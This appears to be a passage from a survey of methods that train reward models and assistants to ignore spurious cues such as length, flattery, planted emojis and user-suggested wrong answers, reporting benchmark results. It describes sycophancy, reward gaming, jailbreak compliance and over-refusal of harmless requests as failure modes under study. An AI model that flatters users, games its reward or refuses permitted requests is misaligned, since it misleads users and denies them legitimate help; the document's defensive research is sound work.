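The models with ties trained on more pairs than the model without them, so extra training could explain part of the gain. But it can't explain the difference between informative and uninformative ties, which was almost 10 points on the reversed test. Even a small share of ties helped a lot. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised adversarial accuracy from 64.1% to 75.5%, and making them 50% raised it to 86.4%.

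In the last row of the table, the model unexpectedly scored lowest on the test with no correlation. If it had stopped using the spurious details, it should have scored about the same on all three tests. If it still relied on them a little, removing the correlation should have lowered its score less than reversing it.

The way the informative ties were built may explain this. All seven details moved together, from best to worst, so the ties constrained only the sum of their effects. A model could give lobby size a positive weight and building age an offsetting one, and still have a margin of zero on every tie. The two weights would also cancel when the correlation reverses for all the details at once, but they would add noise when the details vary separately. In the theory, too, ties reduce weight only along the directions in which the tied options differ.

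### Choosing which ties to use

Ties cost computation and someone has to make them, so it matters which ones a developer trains on. *Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, starts from the gradient of a single tie. Averaged over the two possible winners, it is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d,$$

where *d* is the spurious difference between the responses and *m* is the model's margin between them. If the model already treats the responses as equal, *m* is zero and so is the gradient. The two labels push in opposite directions with equal force, and the tie teaches nothing. A tie with a margin of 2 pushes about 15 times as hard as one with a margin of 0.1 and the same *d*.

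A tie that pushes strongly on the spurious weights doesn't always reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. As the tie moves those weights, the ordinary comparisons shift the other weights, and with several spurious features the overall reliance can even rise. The full calculation, which the paper calls a tie's influence, accounts for this adjustment. It needs a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the DPO loss. When the researchers added ties to a linear model one at a time, the calculation correctly predicted whether reliance would rise or fall for 99.8% of them.

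An alternative that takes less compute is to rank ties by margin size, which requires only running the trained model and the reference model on each response. A large margin indicates that the tie will push the model strongly. The push is also more likely to be in a useful direction if the spurious differences in the ties follow a Gaussian distribution with the same pattern of variation as those in the preference data. The expected benefit of a tie with margin *m* is then proportional to *m* tanh(*m*/2), so it is about six times as large for a margin of 3 as for a margin of 1.

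A developer would use the ranking as follows:

1. Train a model on the ordinary comparisons alone.
2. Make candidate ties by changing the spurious features of winning responses.
3. Keep the ties on which the model's margins are largest, and choose a winner for each at random.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the comparisons and the selected ties.

The researchers tested this on a new version of the hotel task and on a safety task. In the safety task, the preferred response was always the safe one, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis so that safe responses usually had more of them. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 comparisons with a pool of 2,000 candidate ties. The table gives accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed, then with it removed.

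| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, hotels | 74.6 / 85.7 | 92.1 / 92.9 |
| Llama, emojis | 59.3 / 77.5 | 68.4 / 81.3 |
| Qwen, hotels | 27.2 / 70.8 | 62.6 / 80.5 |
| Qwen, emojis | 63.4 / 80.1 | 71.1 / 82.5 |

On the hotel task without ties, Llama scored 30.5% on the reversed test and Qwen scored 12.7%. Llama reached 95.3% with all 2,000 ties, so a quarter of the pool was enough for most of that gain. For Llama, the margin ranking did about as well as the influence calculation on hotels and better on emojis, so the influence calculation's extra computation brought little benefit. The Qwen figures are less reliable because they come from a single run. On hotels, Qwen's accuracy with margin selection fell from 55.7% to 46.0% when the number of ties rose from 300 to 400.

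Using the whole pool left Llama's accuracy on ordinary hotel comparisons unchanged at about 98%. On the emoji test with the original correlation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the emojis had helped to predict the right answer. The same model scored 84.0% with no correlation and 75.5% with a reversed one. All three emoji tests used the same responses and the same numbers of emojis, so the model must still have relied on emojis to some extent.

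Starting the second round of training from the already trained model worked less well than starting afresh. With all 2,000 hotel ties, it raised Llama's accuracy on the test without a correlation from 73.4% to 86.9%, while fresh training reached 95.8%. It also increased the mean squared margin between responses that differed only in spurious details from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas fresh training reduced it to 0.48. Perhaps the second pass over the comparisons enlarged all the margins, including the causal ones, so that the spurious details mattered less in relative terms. Whatever the reason, a short extra round of ties can improve a finished model's accuracy under a shift without making the model less sensitive to the spurious feature.

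### Who decides that two responses are equal?

In these experiments, a program made the ties, either by using the known quality of each hotel or by changing only the emojis. For real responses, a person or a language model has to judge whether two answers are equally good, and that judge may have the same bias that the ties are meant to remove. For example, someone impressed by length may call a long, mediocre answer and a short, good one a tie.

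Suppose a judge values one unit of length as much as half a unit of quality. When the judge declares a tie, the longer response is half a unit lower in quality for every extra unit of length. According to the equilibrium formula, training on these ties pushes the model towards the same trade-off, with a spurious weight half as large as the causal one. The model in the worked example already has that ratio (0.020 to 0.040), so its margin on every such tie is zero. Adding 25% of them does not change its weights, however much the responses differ in length.

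A more careful judge, who values length at a quarter of a unit, would help. With 25% ties and an average squared length difference of 4, the causal weight becomes 0.044 and the spurious weight 0.014. A judge who valued length as highly as quality would raise the spurious weight to 0.028.

Moya and colleagues find that ties need not be exact. In simulations, their method still worked when the tied responses differed slightly in quality, as long as these differences were small compared with the differences in spurious features. But they drew the quality and spurious differences independently. A biased judge links the two systematically, which is a more serious problem than random error.

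According to the paper that proposes tie training, the method can't make a model better than the best available judge of equality, but it can reduce reliance on features that mislead a less careful judge. A developer might collect ordinary preferences from quick ratings and reserve slow, expert evaluation for a smaller set of ties. The method addresses spurious features that a model learns from sound labels, but it doesn't correct unsound labels.

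They also argue that when two responses are nearly equal, a coin flip is safer than asking the judge to pick the slightly better one. A small bias has the most influence on close decisions, so the judge's picks would tend to have more of the spurious feature. This argument is persuasive for pairs that really are close, but a coin flip does not help when the bias determines which pairs count as close.

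Ties might also reduce reliance on features that nobody has identified. If two equally good responses differ in tone, layout and vocabulary, training on them should shrink the weights on all three. This would be a considerable advantage over methods that require someone to name the spurious feature. The theory supports this prediction, but the language-model experiments don't test it, because the researchers already knew the spurious features and designed the ties to target them.

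The evidence from language models is also limited because the models had one and four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants. The hotels were synthetic and the emojis were added to real responses, so these experiments don't show that ties reduce a bias that arose naturally, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Crome, which trains reward models partly on pairs labelled as ties, comes closer to addressing that problem.

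## Can reward models be trained to ignore length, style and flattery?

Biases that arise naturally are harder to correct than planted emojis, because someone first has to establish how much weight a feature deserves. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human votes to do this for five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write two responses to each of 100 questions. The two responses differed mainly in that feature, and the researchers used *RATE*'s double rewriting to cancel side effects of the rewriting. Three people voted on each pair. Crowd workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because the questions needed expertise.

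The study compares these votes with reward models' choices using two measures. Skew is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the human majority on the same pair. A model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if people prefer the longer response in one half of the pairs and the model prefers it in the other half, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

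The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were trained on the same public dataset. They preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Overall, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

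Lists were different because people chose them about as often as the reward models did, which was in 89.5% of pairs. A model that ignored list formatting would therefore agree with people less often. The reward models chose the more agreeable response slightly less often than people, who chose it roughly 50% of the time. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Matching human preferences is a reasonable target for lists, but a developer may want a model that rewards flattery less than the raters do.

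### A correction that can overshoot

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with edited data. For each feature, they looked for training pairs in which neither response had it, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They left the chosen response unchanged and kept it labeled as preferred. They fine-tuned each model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes adding examples from real conversations.

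Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank the better of two responses higher, hardly changed. The table gives the changes by feature, in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
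|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero, and the larger of the two relies on the researchers' own votes. The models favored long responses less than before, but their choices of the better response did not match people's choices much more often.

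Miscalibration probably rose for lists and sycophancy because the new pairs, unlike fair ties, teach the model to penalise these features rather than ignore them. The feature always appears in the losing response. In the earlier worked example of DPO, winners had 0.04 more of the spurious feature than losers on average. If 5% of the pairs were replaced by ones in which the loser had one unit more, the average would become −0.012 and the model would learn to penalise the feature.

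*RewardExplainer* uses the same kind of pair, but it uses an explainer to find the features to inject. This removes the need for a list of suspected biases, though someone still has to decide which discovered features are irrelevant to quality.

### Pairing responses with the wrong prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid naming features by changing the prompt instead of the response. A response has the same length and formatting whatever the prompt, but it can only be a good answer to some prompts. Their method, robust reward model training (RRM), takes the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt and adds the chosen and rejected responses to two other prompts, picked at random. These six responses form 15 pairs:

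- The original pair keeps its label.
- In eight pairs, a response written for the prompt competes with a borrowed one, and the response written for the prompt wins.
- In six pairs, both responses are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

Suppose 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones use bold type, so winners lead losers by 0.6 on average in the original pairs. Half of the borrowed responses use it, so the chosen response leads a borrowed one by 0.3 and the rejected response trails a borrowed one by 0.3. The eight mixed pairs therefore cancel out, and the ties contribute nothing. Over all 15 pairs the average lead falls to 0.6/15 = 0.04, which removes most of the direct incentive to favour bold type.

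However, a model can solve the new pairs just by checking whether each response is on topic. A flexible network could learn to check the topic first and then use bold type to choose between two relevant responses. The method is also poorly suited to sycophancy that depends on the prompt. "You're right" is flattery only if the user has said something wrong, so the response alone doesn't determine whether it is sycophantic.

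RRM nevertheless worked well in practice. It raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 80.61% to 84.15%. It also improved the policy, the language model that learns from the reward. With DPO training, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.46% using the ordinary reward model and 52.49% using RRM. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the cross-prompt pairs effective, and *Selective Tie Learning* counts RRM among the methods closest to its own.

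### Acting on a named feature

If the developer can name and measure the spurious feature, a penalty can act on it without any edited text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by length or another feature, and add the maximum mean discrepancy between the bins' rewards to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L=L_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

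where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin *m*. A second version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. The researchers report that the method reduced biases involving length, sycophancy, irrelevant concepts and demographic groups.

The main version assumes that a good reward model would give long and short responses the same distribution of scores. This assumption fails if thoroughness makes responses longer, because the penalty would then apply even to a reward model that scored only thoroughness. As with the earlier classifiers, reducing the penalty to zero doesn't guarantee that scores are invariant to length.

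Their sycophancy test is a mild one. In the training data, the chosen response began with "Yes, you are right" in 80% of pairs, and the rejected response did in 20%. The user had always suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true, and learning to ignore it is different from learning to resist a user who is wrong.

DynaCF (dynamic counterfactual sensitivity), from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edits text but does not train on the edits. Simple rules remove formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the chosen response. If this greatly changes the model's margin over the rejected response, the model is probably relying on style for that pair, so the pair receives less weight. For an original margin *m* and margins $m_k$ after *K* edits, the sensitivity and weight are

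$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k |m-m_k|+\kappa F,\qquad w=\max(0.1,\;1-s),$$

where *F* is the share of edits that reverse the model's choice and κ sets the penalty for reversals. For example, if removing bold type lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the pair counts for 30% of its usual weight. If the margin only falls to 1.1, the pair keeps 90%.

The weights have to change as the model learns. On RM-Bench, which tests reward models at different levels of difficulty, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 69.0% with ordinary training and 73.1% with DynaCF. With weights fixed before training, it scored 66.4%, because the untrained reward model's sensitivities poorly predicted which shortcuts it would later use. An 8-billion-parameter model gained less from DynaCF, improving from 72.2% to 74.2%.

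The largest gain came on the hardest comparisons, where surface features are least reliable. The smaller model's accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, so it no longer tended to choose the worse response but still did no better than chance. Lowering a pair's weight also discards any information the pair holds about quality, and the method doesn't specify the correct margin.

### Crome edits quality and leaves style unnamed

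Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) takes the opposite approach. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the idea that a response has few causal features and very many spurious ones, so it should be easier to list the causal features. The procedure has five steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that determine the quality of an answer. Factual accuracy and relevance are typical examples.
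2. Gemini rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, while trying to keep everything else the same. The better version wins each pair.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and edited, are placed under an unrelated question and labelled as ties.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data scores the new pairs. The researchers keep those on which it is wrong or unsure.
5. They train the final reward model on the original data and the remaining new pairs.

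The researchers began with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The edits multiplied the data about tenfold, and filtering then cut the training set to about 3.5 times the original size.

For a difference in scores Δ, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The second term has the same effect as a fair coin flip. The experiments used λ = 1. (The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would reward large differences between tied answers.)

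The ties compensate for a weakness of the edits. Suppose Gemini makes an explanation of why bread rises clearer but adds 40 words. Training on a preference for the new version teaches the reward model to value clarity, but also length. If both versions are then paired with a question about tax law, neither answers it, and training on a tie teaches the model not to reward the extra 40 words by themselves. As with RRM, this doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore length when both answers are relevant.

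Srivastava and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for leaving spurious features unnamed. In a simplified model, part of the error in the learned weights is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(k+\ell)/m}$, for *k* causal attributes, ℓ spurious ones and *m* edited examples. Going from 10 attributes in total to 1,000 would multiply this term by only 1.7. But the result assumes that the edits are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The bread example violates the second assumption. Such cases are common, which is why the ties exist.

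### Results for Crome

The team compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM on three base models, training two kinds of reward model from each. A pairwise model takes both responses as input and predicts which is better, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each response separately. The table gives average percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
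| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 | 82.04 | 83.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 | 66.23 | 70.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 |

Crome did best overall in all six rows, and RRM always beat ordinary training. Most of Crome's advantage came from safety and reasoning. For the pairwise 9B model, Crome's accuracy on safety was 87.14%, compared with 74.70% for RRM. On difficult chat comparisons, RRM did better than Crome in three rows.

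reWordBench tests for reliance on spurious features more directly than RewardBench does. It alters RewardBench's examples in ways that should not change the right answer, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or appending irrelevant text. The original data had not been released, so the Crome team rebuilt the benchmark from its description. On the rebuilt version, the pairwise 9B model scored 59.97% with ordinary training, 21.3 points below its RewardBench score. It scored 64.68% with RRM, a drop of 17.9 points, and 72.71% with Crome, a drop of 15.1. Crome's lead on the altered text therefore reflects both greater robustness and higher accuracy on the original examples, but the Crome model is still sensitive to changes that should not matter.

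A further test used best-of-N selection, in which Gemma-2-9B wrote *N* responses to a prompt and the reward model chose one. GPT-4 then compared the responses that different reward models chose. With 4 responses to choose from, Crome's choice won 28.0% of comparisons against RRM's and lost 14.1%, and the rest were ties. With 32, it won 45.5% and lost 22.0%.

The safety results were less encouraging. For every reward model, the selected responses complied with harmful requests more often as *N* increased. Compliance rose less with Crome (from 32.2% at *N* = 2 to 39.4% at *N* = 32) than with ordinary training (from 32.8% to 42.1%). At *N* = 32, the selected responses refused about 6% of harmless requests for each reward model.

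In ablations, every version with some form of tie did better than training on the quality edits alone. Ties between answers placed under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench score. Ties made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, while keeping its own style, gave the best reWordBench score. Both answers in this second kind of tie are relevant to the question, which may explain its advantage on tests where only the surface changes.

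Crome also depends on the model that names the attributes and makes the edits. When the researchers replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, the pairwise 9B model scored 85.15% on RewardBench, and its lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points. On reWordBench it scored 67.90%, and its lead shrank from 8.0 to 3.2 points. The researchers take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method helps beyond the knowledge of the model behind it. That seems fair, but at least half of the original lead probably came from using a stronger model. If the model making the edits treats longer answers as more complete, it could name "completeness" as an attribute, and its edits could then train a length bias into the reward model.

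### Splitting the representation

The remaining methods try to separate quality from style inside the reward model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the model's representation of a response into a causal part $z_c$ and a non-causal part $z_n$. Only $z_c$ feeds into the reward. Their method, CausalRM, minimises

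$$L=L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1 K(z_c)+\lambda_2 K(z_n)+\lambda_3 L_{\text{rec}}-\lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The *K* terms limit how much information each part carries, and the reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation. The last term is the loss of an adversary trained to predict preferences from $z_n$. Gradient reversal, which *CausaLM* also used, trains the representation to make the adversary fail.

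It isn't clear that this objective puts spurious features in the non-causal part. If chosen responses are usually longer, length helps the adversary, so training removes length from the non-causal part. The reconstruction loss then pushes it into the causal part, and only the limit on $z_c$ counteracts this. A more fundamental problem is that the method uses ordinary preference data, without edits, ties or environments to supply the missing causal information.

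The results are better than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with ordinary training, with GoalRM (which adds a contrastive loss) and with InfoRM (which limits the information in the representation but doesn't split it). They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and used each to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The first two columns below are for mathematics problems like those in training. The policy solved 66.9% of these before reinforcement learning.

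The last column shows how many points of accuracy the reward model lost in a separate test on dialogue, compared with training on clean data. For this test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected responses.

| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | Loss from added phrase |
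|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.8 | 11.4 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 | 8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 | 4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 | 1.7 |

InfoRM's result on the added phrase suggests that limiting information provides most of the protection and the split adds a little more. The phrase neither flatters the user nor agrees with anything, although the paper calls this a test of sycophancy. CausalRM's average reward also varied very little with response length, but that comparison used different responses, so it can't show how lengthening the same response would affect its reward.

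Some methods modify the reward model after training. The final reward is usually a weighted sum of the model's last activations, and *HARVE* (2026) edits those weights to remove the directions that distinguish responses that game the reward from good ones. In its tests on eight reward models, this worked better than fine-tuning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to find unreliable features, then suppresses them.

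### Checking whether a response reveals its prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, add a second score to training. If a response addresses its prompt, it should be possible to work out the prompt from the response. Their method, CARP, represents the response by sparse-autoencoder features *u* and trains a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding *x*. The score is the squared error,

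$$s(u,x)=\lVert \hat{L}u+\hat{b}-x\rVert^2,$$

so a lower score means a closer match. The decoder sees four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Their styles differ, while the prompt they answer is the same, so features of style should be of little use for the prediction.

During reward training, the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $s_c$ and $s_r$, enter the preference loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r_c-r_r+k(s_c-s_r)\big).$$

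Suppose the chosen response has a reward 1.0 higher than the rejected one and matches the prompt better, with $k(s_c-s_r)=-0.6$. The loss is 0.51, compared with 0.31 without this term, so training widens the reward gap more. If the chosen response matches the prompt less well, the loss is lower and training widens the gap less. The reward model therefore learns to prefer responses that match their prompts, and the decoder is not needed after training.

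The decoder ranked the original response above a longer or more sycophantic rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But it ranked the human-preferred response above the rejected one in only 48.7% of cases, which is no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the score adds something independent of human labels. It also means the score can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one on the same topic.

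On RewardBench, weighted by the number of comparisons in each category, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 83.22% with ordinary training, 85.93% with RRM and 86.83% with CARP. The 2-billion-parameter model scored higher with RRM (75.51%) than with CARP (74.54%). The comparison with RRM is not exact, because the team had to adapt RRM's ties to a different kind of reward model.

CARP lowered safety accuracy from 89.73% to 88.24% for the larger model and from 83.24% to 79.05% for the smaller one. Refusals often barely mention the harmful request, so they can look off topic. CARP switches off its extra term when the chosen response matches the prompt much less closely than the rejected one does, but this did not fully solve the problem.

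CARP's effect on length was clearer in the rewards than in the responses selected. Between lengthened and shortened versions of the same helpful response, the ordinary model's preferences split about 25 to 75, while CARP's split 48 to 52. In best-of-8 selection, CARP shortened the average response only from 1,667 to 1,611 characters. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%, and the unadjusted rate did not change.

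### What each method needs, and how far it was tested

The methods used different training data and benchmarks, so their scores cannot be ranked against one another. The table compares what each method requires and how the researchers tested it.

| Method | What must be known in advance | Parameters | Compared with | Policy trained on the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | The biased features | 2–27 billion | Same models before correction | No |
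| RRM | No named features | 9 billion | Ordinary training | Yes, with DPO |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | The spurious feature and its value in each response | 8 billion | Ordinary training | Yes |
| DynaCF | Rules for removing surface features | 4 and 8 billion | Ordinary training, published reward models | No |
| Crome | Attributes of quality, named by a language model | 2, 7 and 9 billion | Ordinary training, RRM | No, best-of-N only |
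| CausalRM | No named features | 7 billion | Ordinary training, GoalRM, InfoRM | Yes, with reinforcement learning |
| CARP | Several responses to each prompt, for the decoder | 2 and 9 billion | Ordinary training, RRM | No, best-of-8 only |

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, also tested policies. They trained reward models to be invariant to several shortcuts at once and report that policies trained with these reward models relied less on the shortcuts.

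The last column matters because training pushes a policy toward whatever earns a high reward, including responses unlike any in the reward model's test set. Accuracy on fixed pairs can therefore be misleading. InfoRM's reward model was only 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one on mathematics, yet training on its reward cut the policy's accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0%, while the predicted reward kept diverging from the true score. Best-of-N selection is a less demanding test because it only selects from responses the model would have written anyway.

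## Can assistants learn to ignore irrelevant cues and still use relevant ones?

A better reward model changes an assistant only through the responses it rewards, whereas consistency training changes the assistant directly. This method trains the assistant to behave the same on a prompt and on a second version of that prompt with an added cue.

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C and adds "I believe the answer is B". The model usually chooses C without the added sentence but often switches to B with it. The user's belief does not determine which option is correct, so adding the sentence is a label-preserving edit. The model's behaviour on the plain prompt therefore serves as the training target for the prompt with the added sentence, and nobody has to write or label an answer.

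A user's stated answer may be informative, because users are sometimes right. An ideal assistant would give it little weight on questions the assistant can answer reliably without it, and more weight on other questions.

### Four kinds of consistency

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, treat the existing methods as versions of one general loss. With the original model's behaviour as the reference, it is

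$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,f_0(x)\big)\big].$$

Here *x* is the plain prompt and *x̃* is the same prompt with the cue. The function *f* extracts whatever should stay the same from the model being trained (θ) and from the original (0), and *d* measures the difference. Pair penalties for classifiers have the same form, but there are more things to compare in an assistant.

The simplest choice is the output. Chua and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as bias-augmented consistency training.

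In this method, called output consistency, the original model answers the prompt without the cue, and the developer then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer when the cue is present. If the original model picks B in 20% of its attempts without the cue, B is the target in about 20% of the examples with the cue, so the loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model picks B at that same rate with the cue.

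Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare internal activations instead. For the activations *h* at layer *l* and token position *t*, their loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{0,t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training at every position was unstable. These tokens include the whole question if the cue comes first, but there are almost none to compare if the cue comes last.

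Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the plain prompt into the model's run on the cued prompt. With this change, a 2-billion-parameter model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at only one layer gave 65%, so the loss covers every layer.

Gautam and colleagues introduced attention consistency, a loss that compares a model's attention patterns with and without the cue. For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on. The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the head's weights in the two cases, which is 0 when they are identical and 0.69 when they don't overlap. If a head splits its weight equally between two options without the cue, but 90 to 10 with it, the divergence is 0.10.

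Rate matching, a 2026 method from Imran and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued letter equally often with and without the cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, give the reward for one sampled answer as

$$r=-(\hat p-p_{\text{ref}})(a-\hat p),$$

where *a* is 1 if the answer is the cued letter and 0 otherwise. The two rates are the shares of sampled answers that give the cued letter with the cue ($\hat p$) and without it ($p_{\text{ref}}$). If the model picks B 70% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, each B earns −0.15 and every other answer earns 0.35. Once the rates are equal, every answer earns zero.

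### Resistance to wrong suggestions and harmful requests

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They compared output consistency and activation consistency with DPO, which used the model's answer to the plain prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the cued prompt as the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on questions without a suggestion.

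| Model | Before training | Output consistency | Activation consistency | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 |

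The two consistency methods did about equally well on the Gemma models. Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions, improved only slightly. When the targets came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, instead of from Gemini's own answers, Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

A jailbreak is also an added cue, since it wraps a harmful request in text that makes the model more likely to comply. The team trained only on examples in which the model had refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. Averaged over two test sets, Gemini complied with 57.5% of wrapped harmful requests before training, 38.1% after training for activation consistency and 5.7% after training for output consistency.

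Output consistency, the stronger defence, also made Gemini answer fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The share it answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5% after output consistency, and to 88.3% after activation consistency. The training data contained only requests that the model should refuse, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless lookalikes would reduce the problem.

In both experiments, the training answers came from a fixed copy of the model. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model being trained write its own answer *y* to the cued prompt. The original model then scores each token of that answer as if it were answering the plain prompt:

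$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

Training makes tokens with a positive δ less likely. If the current model gives "B" a probability of 0.7 with the cue and the original model gives it 0.2 without the cue, δ is 1.25. The answers the model trains on change as the model changes, so it learns from its current mistakes.

Across three models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with offline output consistency and to 8.1% with the on-policy version. The offline method lowered one model's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the on-policy version kept them within about 7 points of the original. Each on-policy step takes more compute because the model has to generate new answers.

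Both versions stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. Against an attacker trained separately on each model, the on-policy version still resisted the attacks about 99% of the time. The size of its advantage is unclear, because the paper gives the attacker's success rate against the offline version as 13% in the abstract, 87% in the introduction and 5% on average in the results.

Han and colleagues also swapped the prompts to teach models to *use* information. The original model was given a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the model being trained was given only a parent's request for a recipe. On safety topics absent from training, on-policy training did better than offline training for two of the three models and about the same for the third. The developer's choice of reference prompt therefore determines whether the model learns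 to ignore information or to supply it, but neither choice teaches the model to tell whether a particular cue is relevant.

### What four methods taught two models

Gupta and colleagues tested this directly. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with all four consistency methods on the same 1,213 questions, always placing the cue before the question. They recorded predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored were correct.

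All four methods reduced agreement with wrong suggestions. Gemma originally followed 49% of wrong suggestions on questions it could otherwise answer. This fell to between 9% (rate matching) and 26% (attention consistency). Llama's rate fell from 56% to between 4% (rate matching) and 35% (output consistency).

The improvement transferred only partly to five other kinds of cue, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation. Llama trained with output consistency followed these cues as often as before, 42% of the time. Gautam and colleagues had found that attention consistency almost eliminated the effect of cues in a held-out test, but that test used new questions with familiar cue wordings.

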